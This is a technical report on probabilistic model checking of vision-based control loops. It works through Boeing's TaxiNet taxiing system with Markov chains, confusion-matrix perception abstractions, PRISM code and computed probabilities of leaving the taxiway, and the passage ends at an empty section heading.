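# Probabilistic model checking of camera-based control loops, with aircraft taxiing as the main case

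## The camera-guided taxiing loop and how a Markov chain describes it

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with partly random behaviour is to reach a state its designers want to avoid. An engineer writes a model with a finite number of states and a probability for each change of state, and a program calculates the likelihood from that model. Since at least 2021, researchers have applied the method to vehicles that steer by camera. In these vehicles, a neural network estimates the surroundings or the vehicle's own position from each image, and its estimates are often slightly wrong. For an aircraft that taxis itself using such a network, the developer, and later the regulator, will ask how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway.

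### The loop and its parts

Boeing has built an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides it into four parts. A camera on the aircraft photographs the pavement ahead. From the colour image (360 × 200 pixels), TaxiNet, a neural network with 24 layers, estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, in metres) and the heading error (the angle between its heading and that line, in degrees). A controller turns the two estimates into a steering command, and the aircraft moves. Its new position determines what the camera photographs next, which makes the system a closed loop.

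Boeing and its partners set two limits based on the dimensions of the taxiway. The cross-track error must never exceed 8 metres, because beyond that the aircraft has left the pavement (an excursion). The heading error must never exceed 35 degrees, because beyond that the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give equations of motion for a smaller variant of the task, which they set on a runway. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing taxis at 5 metres per second, and a small network works from images of only 8 × 16 grey pixels. With $p$ for the cross-track error, $\theta$ for the heading error, $\phi$ for the steering angle, $v$ for the speed, $L$ for the 5 metres between front and back wheels and $\Delta t$ for the time step, each step of the motion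 is

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi .$$

A heading error carries the aircraft sideways, and steering changes the heading. The controller uses the rule $\phi = -0.74p - 0.44\theta$, in which each term steers against one of the two errors. It receives only the network's estimates of $p$ and $\theta$, not their true values.

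Those estimates are rough. On 11,108 test images, Boeing's TaxiNet was off by an average of 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 7.86 degrees would, without correcting it, drift sideways by about 0.7 metres every second and cross the 8-metre limit in roughly twelve seconds. A working loop keeps taking new images and correcting itself, so the average error alone is a poor guide to whether the aircraft will cross the limit.

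### Why the error rate of single images is not enough

Engineers call a property open-loop if they can test it on one input at a time. *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (Katz, 2023) gives two examples from collision avoidance. The rule "descend if the other aircraft is above and both are flying level" is open-loop, while "the aircraft should not collide" is closed-loop because it depends on a whole sequence of advisories and where each one takes the aircraft. Staying on the taxiway is also a closed-loop property.

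In a control loop, a later correct estimate can undo the effect of an earlier error. Suppose TaxiNet estimates that an aircraft is a metre to the right of the line when it is on the line. The controller steers left, so the next image is taken from slightly left of the line. If the estimate from that image is correct, the controller steers the aircraft back.

Errors can also lead to more errors, because TaxiNet is less accurate when the aircraft is far from the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the width of the taxiway into five cells and counted how often TaxiNet's reading fell in the right one. It was right for 84.2% of the images taken around the centre line, but for only 25.4% of those from the leftmost cell and 35.6% of those from the rightmost. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy at the centre to training, which mostly used scenes of an aircraft following the line.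 TaxiNet placed 38.2% of the images from the leftmost cell at the centre. If the heading also looks straight, the controller then holds its course a few metres from the edge. The overall accuracy of 62.39% does not reflect this problem, because it averages over positions where errors have very different consequences.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a pendulum that a motor must keep upright using a camera. When the pendulum leans by 0.2, a reading of 0.4 still produces a push towards the vertical, but a reading of 0.0 produces no push, so the pendulum keeps falling. Mean squared error, the usual training measure, scores these two errors equally because both readings are off by 0.2.

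There is also some evidence from driving, though it concerns planned paths rather than position readings. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven driving systems on the distance between their planned paths and recorded ones, and on their scores in simulated closed-loop driving. The rank correlation was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from chance with seven systems (p = 0.43). The system with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score. Another single-shot measure, which accounts for collisions, road edges and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with driving scores over eight systems. The samples are small, but the results suggest that measurements on single inputs can be informative about the loop when they account for the consequences of errors. A model of the loop does that systematically.

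### Markov chains and the questions put to them

A discrete-time Markov chain is a finite set of states, each with fixed probabilities for which state comes next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones. In an invented three-state example, the aircraft is near the centre of the taxiway, near its edge, or off it, and each step is one round of the loop.

| From | to centre | to edge | to off |
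|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| edge | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The state "off" is absorbing, meaning that it leads only to itself. Modellers make failure states absorbing so that an aircraft that leaves the taxiway at any point still counts as off at the end. The probability of being off after ten steps then equals the probability of having left at any time during them. Păsăreanu and colleagues mark errors similarly, with the value −1 for either cross-track or heading error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which continues the method, has one designated error state.

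Let $c_n$ be the probability of leaving the taxiway within $n$ steps from the centre, and $e_n$ the same from the edge. Both are zero for $n = 0$, and the rows of the table give

$$c_n = 0.9\,c_{n-1} + 0.1\,e_{n-1}, \qquad e_n = 0.6\,c_{n-1} + 0.3\,e_{n-1} + 0.1 .$$

An aircraft that starts at the centre has probability 0 of leaving the taxiway within one step, 0.01 within two, 0.022 within three and about 0.106 within ten.

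Now suppose the network does worse near the edge, so that the row for "edge" becomes 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The ten-step probability rises to about 0.295. An average over all the images of a typical run would change much less than the risk, because the aircraft still spends most of its time near the centre, where nothing has changed.

An engineer can put such questions to a program in a precise notation called PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). In *The P operator*, a page of the manual for the model checker PRISM, `F` means "eventually" and `P=?` is a query for a probability, so `P=? [ F error ]` means "what is the probability of ever reaching an error state?" A requirement with a threshold, such as `P<0.1 [ F error ]`, has a yes-or-no answer. Replacing `F` with `F<=10` limits the question to errors reached within 10 steps.

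Without a bound on the number of steps, the probability of reaching "off" in the three-state example is 1, because the aircraft can get there from any state and, given unlimited time, it will. The same holds for any finite chain in which failure stays reachable from every state. Păsăreanu and colleagues write their two questions without a bound, as `P=? [ F (cte=-1) ]` and `P=? [ F (he=-1) ]`, but their model contains a step counter that stops the aircraft's motion after a chosen number of steps, N. Their results therefore depend on N and mean little unless it is given.

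PRISM reads models in its own language, as a list of commands. Each has a condition, followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. With the states numbered 0, 1 and 2, the original row for "edge" becomes

`[] s=1 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.3:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);`

where `s'` is the value of `s` after the step. Storm, another widely used checker, accepts the same language, as Hensel, Junges and colleagues describe in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020). Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, break the work into three steps. The program first expands the description into an explicit list of states and transitions. It then simplifies the model and solves a set of equations much like the two above, with one unknown per state. Finally it can return diagnostic information along with the number. Because the program works through every reachable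 state instead of sampling runs, it also accounts for failures so rare that a simulation might never produce one. The number it returns is, of course, only as good as the probabilities in the model.

Sometimes an engineer does not know every probability. For example, worn paint may make the network worse near the edge, but nobody knows how often the paint is worn. A Markov decision process (MDP) handles this by allowing several possible rows in some states, with no probability attached to the choice between them. A policy is a rule that settles every choice, and fixing one turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain. Conversely, a Markov chain is an MDP with one choice per state. The queries `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` compute the lowest and highest probabilities over all policies. If both versions of the "edge" row are available at every visit to the edge, the ten-step probability lies between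 0.106 and 0.295. The upper figure comes from assuming worn paint every time, which may be too pessimistic but requires no estimate of how common worn paint is.

### Why a proof about the network does not settle the matter

Proving that the network always steers correctly, without using probabilities, is hard because its inputs are images. Verification programs can prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a bounded region. If a controller received cross-track and heading error directly, that region would be a rectangle. But even the shrunken images in the study by Katz and colleagues have 128 pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of 128 grey values look like a runway. Proofs about small disturbances of a given image are feasible, but they don't cover changes such as different light or skid marks.

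Katz and colleagues got around this by training a second network to draw runway images for any given position and heading. They joined it to the controller and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image this generator can draw. A real camera may still produce images that the generator cannot. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, also accept that, because a camera has no closed-form description, a guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the image model is faithful. On a benchmark for emergency braking with grey images, their proof procedure resolves every starting state, while the best earlier verifier left 38% unresolved. With colour images it resolves over 80%. For taxiing, they tested how faithfully their model reproduces camera frames but did not run the proof procedure.

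Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, point out that verification methods for neural networks concentrate on robustness to changes in the input, which cannot establish properties of the whole system. A Markov chain covers the whole system, but Păsăreanu and colleagues still have to assume that their test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in operation, and that this mix of images does not change over time.

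### Where the method came from

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to use a network's confusion matrix to calculate the probability that a vehicle meets its requirements. The confusion matrix is a table of how often the network reports each class for each true class, and developers routinely compute it. The paper's example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a sidewalk next to cell 57 that has a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing on it. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise.

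For each state of the car and each class the network might report, they look up what the controller would do and add the matrix's probability for that report to the corresponding transition. This gives a separate Markov chain for each of the three true situations, and Storm computes the probabilities.

In their main matrix, the network labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as an object 2 times and as an empty sidewalk 3 times. The probability of stopping in time can be checked by hand for a car that starts at speed 10. If it slows by one unit per step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which is all the road it has before cell 56, so it must brake at every step. In the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "object" makes it brake, with probability 12/15. In the last step, only "pedestrian" does, with probability 10/15. The probability of stopping in time is therefore (12/15)⁹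 × 10/15, or about 0.0895 (the paper prints 0.895, evidently a misplaced decimal point). The car stops in time about one time in eleven, even though the network labels pedestrians correctly two times in three. Slower cars are more likely to stop in time because they can recover from a mistake.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between missing real pedestrians and detecting ones that weren't there. A network tuned to miss fewer pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for a real one, but also more likely to stop when there was none. Neither setting was best for all the requirements. The example is simple in that the scene never changes, the matrices are not tied to any particular network, and each reading is independent of the one before.

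*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that searches for good controllers using a model of the complete system that includes confusion matrices. The model has separate variables for the true state of the environment and the network's output about that state. The controller can respond only to the network's output, even though safety depends on the true state.

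Several of the same researchers then worked with Boeing on the 2023 study of TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues took the controller as given and asked how safe the loop was. They replaced the camera and the network in the model with a single probabilistic map that gives, for each true cell, the probability of every cell TaxiNet might report. The size of this perception abstraction depends on the number of cells, not on the number of parameters in the network. Building it requires running TaxiNet on test images whose true positions are known, but doesn't require a model of the camera or access to the network's inner workings.

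## Building the Markov chain from a test set of images

Păsăreanu and colleagues published the complete code of their taxiing model, about 125 lines in PRISM's language. They built it using 11,108 images from Boeing with known positions and headings, a copy of TaxiNet to run on those images, and simple rules for the controller and the aircraft.

### Cutting position and heading into cells

TaxiNet's two estimates can take any value within a range, but a Markov chain has a finite number of states. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore divided the taxiway's 16-metre width into five cells of 3.2 metres each, and the 70-degree heading range into three cells of about 23 degrees each.

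| Quantity | Cell | Number in the code | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-track error (`cte`) | far left | 3 | −8.0 to −4.8 m |
| | left | 1 | −4.8 to −1.6 m |
| | centre | 0 | −1.6 to 1.6 m |
| | right | 2 | 1.6 to 4.8 m |
| | far right | 4 | 4.8 to 8.0 m |
| heading error (`he`) | pointing left | 1 | −35 to −11.67° |
| | straight | 0 | −11.67 to 11.66° |
| | pointing right | 2 | 11.66 to 35° |

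The five positions and three headings combine into fifteen safe states. TaxiNet never returns the error value −1, because its outputs always fall within the limits, but the model can still reach an error state through the rules for the aircraft's motion.

From here on, a reading counts as correct if it falls in the same cell as the true value, whatever the size of the error. If an aircraft is 1.5 metres left of the line and TaxiNet places it 1.5 metres to the right, the reading is correct because both values lie in the centre cell. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres to the right and TaxiNet places it 1.7 metres to the right, the reading is wrong because 1.7 metres lies outside that cell. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, an earlier study of the network on its own, *Case Study* by Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, accepted any reading within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the truth.

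The cells also limit which requirements can be checked with the model. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for an earlier version of TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. This can't be checked with a model whose centre cell extends 1.6 metres to each side, because that cell includes positions both inside and outside the limit. The choice of cells also affects the computed probabilities.

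### Counting the readings

The next step is to run TaxiNet on every test image and count how often each true cell led to each reading. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as pointing left | Read as pointing right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| pointing left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| pointing right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

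Dividing each count by the total of its row turns this confusion matrix into the perception abstraction. If $C[s,y]$ is the number of images with true cell $s$ and reading $y$, the estimated probability of reading $y$ in cell $s$ is

$$\alpha(s)(y) = \frac{C[s,y]}{\sum_{y'} C[s,y']} .$$

When the aircraft points straight, TaxiNet outputs "straight" with probability 4748/7035 = 0.675, "pointing left" with probability 2139/7035 = 0.304 and "pointing right" with probability 148/7035 = 0.021. When it points left, TaxiNet outputs "pointing left" with probability 0.957 and "straight" with probability 91/2101 = 0.043. When it points right, the probabilities of "straight", "pointing left" and "pointing right" are 0.377, 0.107 and 0.516.

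Because each row has its own total, the share of test images from each cell does not have to match how often a taxiing aircraft visits that cell. An engineer can add images from the edge of the taxiway to improve the estimates there without distorting the other rows. The overall accuracy, however, depends on the mix of images. TaxiNet's heading accuracy is 69.99% (7,775 correct readings out of 11,108 images), and it would rise if the test set held more images of aircraft pointing left.

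The same procedure gives the table for position, here arranged from left to right across the taxiway:

| True position | Read as far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| far left | 101 | 145 | 152 | 0 | 0 | 398 |
| left | 11 | 992 | 1,686 | 4 | 0 | 2,693 |
| centre | 0 | 40 | 3,440 | 604 | 0 | 4,084 |
| right | 0 | 4 | 1,119 | 2,173 | 8 | 3,304 |
| far right | 0 | 0 | 151 | 254 | 224 | 629 |

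A count of zero becomes a probability of zero in the model, although a few hundred images cannot show that a reading never occurs. The published probabilities have three decimals, and one differs slightly from the counts. The code uses 0.627 for reading "left" as "centre", but 1686/2693 is 0.626, presumably because the row would otherwise add up to 0.999.

### What the counts show about TaxiNet

TaxiNet's position reading falls in the right cell for 62.39% of the images, and accuracy drops from the centre outwards. Most of the wrong readings in the outer cells place the aircraft closer to the centre line than it is.

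The network also recognises 95.7% of the images in which the aircraft points left, but only 51.6% of those in which it points right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the cause. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports that the camera is on the right wing and faces forward. This makes the explanation plausible, but neither study tests it by moving the camera.

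TaxiNet reads position more accurately for images from the right cell, where it is correct 65.8% of the time, than for those from the left cell, where it is correct 36.8% of the time. It misplaces centred aircraft to the right 604 times and to the left 40 times. Its position readings therefore tend to be too far right. Its heading readings tend to be too far left, as it reads 30.4% of the straight images as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right.

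TaxiNet rarely confused left and right when estimating position. It classified four images from the left cell as "right" and four from the right cell as "left", and it never confused either outermost cell with the other side. Păsăreanu and colleagues' remark that TaxiNet makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking an aircraft on the left of the line for one on the right, is therefore nearly true for position. It does not hold for heading, because TaxiNet classified 211 of the 1,972 images of an aircraft pointing right (more than one in ten) as "pointing left". A controller that acts on such a reading steers further to the right.

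Developers can use the tables to see which scenes the network needs more training on, even without building the rest of the model. Boeing was retraining TaxiNet based on these results when the paper appeared.

### The controller as a table

The controller in the model chooses among three commands: go straight, turn left or turn right. It sees only the reported cells.

| Reported position | Reported straight | Reported pointing left | Reported pointing right |
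|---|---|---|---|
| left or far left | turn right | turn right | straight |
| centre | straight | turn right | turn left |
| right or far right | turn left | straight | turn left |

An aircraft that is left of the line and pointing right, or right of the line and pointing left, is already on its way back to it, so the controller lets it continue.

"Left" and "far left" lead to the same command, as do "right" and "far right", so confusing the two cells on one side is harmless in this model. Counting such readings as correct raises TaxiNet's accuracy for position from 62.4% to 66.2%. TaxiNet identifies the correct side for 67.6% of the images taken to the right of the centre cell, but for only 40.4% of those taken to the left of it.

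Other taxiing systems have controllers that are harder to put in a table. Akinwande and colleagues use the steering rule given in the previous section, whose command can take any value in a range. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a related system with a wing camera and images of the same size, but its proportional-integral-derivative controller responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. To include this controller in a Markov chain, an engineer would have to make some record of past readings part of the state, because the next state may depend only on the present one. The controller in the TaxiNet model has no memory, which helps to keep the model small. Badithela and colleagues note that their construction extends easily to a controller that chooses its commands at random with fixed probabilities.

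### The aircraft's motion as rules between cells

The published code has a separate rule for every combination of position, heading and command that can occur. All of them follow one pattern, which is easier to see with the cells renumbered from left to right. Let $x$ be the position, from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), and let $h$ be the heading, with −1 for left, 0 for straight and 1 for right. Let the command $u$ be −1, 0 or 1 in the same way. Then

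$$h' = h + u, \qquad x' = x + h' .$$

A turn changes the heading by one cell. The aircraft then moves one cell sideways in the direction of its new heading $h'$, or stays in its cell if $h'$ is straight. The aircraft has exceeded the heading limit if $h'$ is outside the range −1 to 1, and has left the taxiway if its new sideways position $x'$ is outside the range −2 to 2.

These rules keep the structure of the continuous equations in the previous section but are much coarser. Every sideways move covers a whole cell, or 3.2 metres, and an aircraft that counts as straight does not drift at all, even though its true heading error may be as large as 11 degrees. The code doesn't specify a speed or duration for a step. At 5 metres per second and a heading error of 23 degrees, an aircraft would take about 1.6 seconds to move 3.2 metres sideways, so one round might represent roughly that much time.

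The motion involves no chance. Nor does the controller, so all the randomness in the model comes from TaxiNet's readings.

### Joining the parts in PRISM

PRISM applies whichever command has a condition that currently holds, whatever the order of the commands in the file. To make the parts of the model act in turn, Păsăreanu and colleagues add a program counter, `pc`, which records which part acts next. When `pc` is 0, a run-time guard can be included to reject doubtful images, but the basic model lets every image pass. At 1 the model draws a position reading, at 2 it draws a heading reading, at 3 the controller chooses a command and at 4 the aircraft moves. The counter then returns to 0, or goes to 5 if the aircraft has exceeded a limit.

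The following lines, slightly shortened, trace a single mistake through the loop. The aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight, and TaxiNet has already reported its position correctly.

`[] he=0 & pc=2 -> ... + 0.304:(he_est'=1)&(pc'=3) + ...;`

This is the first row of the heading table, with dots replacing the readings "straight" and "pointing right". The variable `he` holds the true heading, and `he_est` holds the heading TaxiNet reports. Suppose the model draws the option shown, so TaxiNet reports "pointing left".

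`[] cte_est=0 & he_est=1 & pc=3 -> 1:(a'=2)&(pc'=4);`

When the aircraft is reported to be centred and pointing left, the controller turns it right (command 2). This condition depends only on the reported values.

`[] cte=0 & he=0 & a=2 & pc=4 & k<N -> 1:(cte'=2)&(he'=2)&(pc'=0)&(k'=k+1);`

The motion depends on the true values. The aircraft was actually pointing straight, so the turn takes it into the right-hand cell, pointing right. The counter `k` goes up by one and the next round begins.

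`[] cte=4 & he=0 & a=2 & pc=4 & k<N -> 1:(cte'=-1)&(pc'=5);`

This last line applies to an aircraft that is already in the far right cell, where turning right takes it off the taxiway. No command has a condition with `pc=5`, so the run ends in that state.

One round of the loop takes five PRISM steps, so a query such as `F<=10`, which counts PRISM steps, would cover only two rounds. The model therefore needs `k` to count rounds. Since `k` starts at 1 and the aircraft moves only while `k` is less than N, a run contains at most N − 1 moves. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* uses the same arrangement with three steps per round, one each for perception, controller and motion.

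### The probability of moving from one state to another

Leaving out the intermediate steps, the whole construction amounts to one formula. Let $g(y)$ be the command that the controller gives for reading $y$, and let $f(s,u)$ be the state that follows from state $s$ under command $u$. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one round is

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y} \alpha(s)(y)\,\bigl[f(s,g(y)) = s'\bigr],$$

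where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the total probability of all the readings that would make the controller send the aircraft from $s$ to $s'$. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* gives the formula in this form, except that it prints $f(g(y))$ and so omits the current state, which its own definition of $f$ includes. The formula of Badithela and colleagues for the car and the pedestrian is the same sum.

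In the TaxiNet model a reading is a pair, and its probability is the product of the two table entries. For an aircraft in the centre that points straight, the nine possible pairs group into three commands:

| Command | Reported position and heading | Probability | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight | centre and straight; left and pointing right; right and pointing left | 0.614 | centre, straight |
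| turn right | centre and pointing left; left and straight; left and pointing left | 0.266 | right, pointing right |
| turn left | centre and pointing right; right and straight; right and pointing right | 0.121 | left, pointing left |

The correct reading has a probability of 0.842 × 0.675 = 0.568. The controller holds its course slightly more often than that, mainly because errors in the position and heading readings sometimes cancel out. When it turns by mistake, it turns right more than twice as often as left.

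The lopsided heading readings have a larger effect on the heading limit. If an aircraft in the centre points right, the controller has a 9.5% probability of turning it further right, which takes it past the limit in a single round. If the aircraft points left, the probability that the controller turns it further left and past the limit is 0.6%.

### Separate tables or one joint table

Multiplying the two entries assumes that, once the true state is fixed, errors in position and heading are independent, and that heading errors do not depend on where the aircraft is. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that they did this to simplify the model and that a joint table for pairs of position and heading would be more precise. A joint table would also spread the data more thinly, because it has 225 entries, compared with 34 in the two separate tables combined. The 398 images from the far left cell,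 for example, would be divided among three rows.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* uses joint tables for the same network and prints parts of two, one for bright images and one for dark ones. Their sum can be used to check one state of the simpler model, in which the aircraft is in the left cell and points straight. TaxiNet read 600 images of this state correctly, 804 as centred and pointing left, and 248 as centred and straight. The controller turns right, towards the line, after either of the first two readings and holds its course after the third.

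Even allowing for the columns that the paper leaves out, the aircraft would hold its course for at most 20% of these images. The simpler model, which multiplies the separate tables, gives 43%, so in this state it greatly overstates the chance that the aircraft fails to correct its position. It treats errors in position and heading as independent, but in the data they often occur together and lead to the right command. The model may still not overstate the overall risk, since it could err in the other direction in other states.

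The readings also don't have to be the same kind as the true states. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* allows any finite set of readings, because many networks estimate only part of the state. If a network reported position but not heading, its table would have fifteen rows and five columns, but the formula for $P(s,s')$ would stay the same.

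### Tables that change with distance

A car's chance of making an error in recognising a pedestrian depends on how far away the pedestrian is. The 2021 model used one confusion matrix for every distance. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) replaced it with a separate matrix for each 10-metre interval, up to 100 metres. They build the chain by taking each state's transition probabilities from the matrix for the distance to the pedestrian in that state.

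They tested this with YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on 85 street scenes from the nuScenes driving data set. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has 40 labelled frames from the car's front camera, and a laser scanner supplies the distances. Among objects less than 10 metres away, the detector recognised 31 of 152 pedestrians and 165 of 830 other objects. It missed the rest and never confused the two classes.

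A car that must stop for a group of pedestrians needs to detect that someone is there, but not every person. Badithela and colleagues therefore built a second kind of matrix, which counts each distance interval in each image once, according to whether it contains at least one pedestrian, at least one other object, both or neither. The detector was right for 22 of the 81 images that had only pedestrians within 10 metres, or 27%, compared with 20% when pedestrians were counted individually.

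Both changes raised the computed probability that the car meets its requirements. Using a separate matrix for each distance roughly doubled it at low speeds, but it was still only around 20% for the slowest car. The researchers attribute the low probability to the detector, which used a single camera, did not track objects between frames, and had been trained on a different data set. The probability came close to 1 with randomly generated matrices in which the detector recognises more than 99% of pedestrians.

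Using separate matrices for different distances should improve accuracy, because a single matrix also applies errors made on distant objects to close ones. But a higher result is not necessarily more accurate, since each matrix is estimated from only a fraction of the data, and Badithela and colleagues left a comparison with real hardware to future work.

The TaxiNet model already has some of this flexibility. Position is part of the state, so the probabilities of position errors change as the aircraft moves across the taxiway. The probabilities of heading errors change with position only if the engineer uses a joint table.

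### What the test images have to represent

Many different images can correspond to the same position, depending on light, weather and the condition of the camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore describe the camera as a source of random images, with one distribution $c(s)$ for each state $s$. If $p$ is the network, the probability they want is

$$\alpha(s)(y) = \Pr_{\text{img} \sim c(s)}\bigl[p(\text{img}) = y\bigr].$$

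The counts in the confusion matrix estimate this number only if the test images for each state are independent draws from $c(s)$ and $c(s)$ stays the same over time.

The first condition concerns how Boeing collected the images. Consecutive frames of one video look almost alike, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand images from different days. The paper calls the data set representative but does not describe how Boeing gathered it. An alternative, used in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), is to start from recorded runs of the complete system. This method treats the camera and the network as a black box and takes the controller and the motion as known. Recorded runs contain the situations that the loop leads to, but may include few images from the edge of the taxiway if the aircraft rarely goes there.

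The second condition fails if the airport repaints its lines, or if the aircraft taxis at night more often than in the test set. Each row of the table is an average over the conditions in the test images, so a different mix of conditions changes the row even if the network stays the same. Păsăreanu and colleagues call relaxing these assumptions "a challenging but important task" and planned further experiments with images from a wider range of conditions.

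The test images must also be spread across each cell in the way that real positions are, because an aircraft 5 metres from the line and one 7.9 metres from it share a row. Finally, the chain draws each round's reading regardless of the previous one, although a skid mark or a patch of glare that misleads TaxiNet in one image may still be in view in the next.

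## Computing the probability of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues start each run with the aircraft in the centre cell, pointing straight. It needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway and at least two to exceed the heading limit, so simple arithmetic is enough to work out the earliest failures. The researchers published their results as curves. Unless credited to a source, the numbers below were calculated for this report from their counts and rules.

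### The first three moves by hand

The command probabilities for the first move are already known, and the next move requires the same kind of probabilities for each new state. Take an aircraft whose first move took it into the right cell, pointing right. TaxiNet reports its position as right or far right with probability 0.660 and as centre with probability 0.339. It reports the heading as pointing right with probability 0.516, straight with 0.377 and pointing left with 0.107. The controller holds its course if the aircraft appears to be centred and straight (0.339 × 0.377 = 0.128), or on the right and pointing left (0.660 × 0.107 = 0.071). One more combination, which is very rare, brings the total to 0.199. The other states work the same way:

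| True state | Turn left | Hold course | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre, straight | 0.121 | 0.614 | 0.266 |
| right, pointing right | 0.764 | 0.199 | 0.037 |
| far right, pointing right | 0.802 | 0.172 | 0.026 |
| left, pointing left | 0.0001 | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| far left, pointing left | 0 | 0.017 | 0.983 |

To leave the taxiway in three moves, the aircraft has to make one wrong turn and then fail to correct it twice. On the right-hand side, it turns into the right cell, holds its course into the far right cell and holds its course again off the edge. The probability of this path is

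$$0.266 \times 0.199 \times 0.172 = 0.0091 .$$

The mirror-image path to the left has probability 0.121 × 0.029 × 0.017, or about 0.00006. Leaving on the right is therefore more than 150 times as likely, even though TaxiNet's position readings are more accurate on that side. The difference comes from the heading readings, which are far more reliable when the aircraft points left than when it points right. In longer runs, about 99% of the model's excursions still happen at the right edge.

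The aircraft can exceed the heading limit sooner. If the controller turns right twice in a row, the heading moves from the straight cell to the right-pointing cell and then past 35 degrees. This has probability 0.266 × 0.037 = 0.0098, and two left turns in a row add almost nothing to the total.

The following table shows how the probability spreads over the states. To compute each column from the previous one, we multiply every entry by the command probabilities of its state and add up the products that lead to the same new state.

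| State | After 1 move | After 2 moves | After 3 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre, straight | 0.614 | 0.377 | 0.231 |
| right, pointing right | 0.266 | 0.163 | 0.100 |
| left, pointing left | 0.121 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| right, straight | 0 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| left, straight | 0 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| far right, pointing right | 0 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| all other safe states | 0 | 0.003 | 0.209 |
| heading limit exceeded | 0 | 0.0098 | 0.0172 |
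| off the taxiway | 0 | 0 | 0.0091 |

The heading failures rise to 0.0172 on the third move because some aircraft made their first wrong turn a move later, and others reached the far right cell and then turned right again. After three moves, 2.6% of runs have failed in one way or the other.

### Longer horizons

The results for three moves are for a horizon (the number of control steps covered) of N = 4, because the code allows N − 1 moves.

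A program can extend this calculation to many steps. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Advanced model checking* describe the standard version, which works backwards from the failure states. The program makes the failure states absorbing and creates a list with a 1 for each failure state and a 0 for every other state. It then multiplies this list by the matrix of transition probabilities once per step. After *h* multiplications, the list contains the probability of failing within *h* steps from each possible starting state. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps. For the TaxiNet model, Păsăreanu and colleagues report that PRISM computed the excursion probability at N = 30 in less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

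Continuing the calculation gives these values:

| Horizon N | Moves | Off the taxiway | Heading limit exceeded | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.156 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.330 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.213 | 0.255 | 0.468 |

The two failure columns add up to the total, apart from rounding, because a run ends at its first failure. An aircraft that has turned more than 35 degrees away from the line may well roll off the pavement a moment later, but the model stops the run at the turn and counts it under heading, not excursion. A developer who quoted only the excursion probability of 0.213 would leave out more than half of the failures.

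The risk per move levels off by about the sixth move, and from then on roughly 2.3% of the remaining aircraft fail on each move. By then only about 30% of the remaining aircraft are centred and straight, compared with all aircraft at the start.

### From a horizon to a trip or an hour

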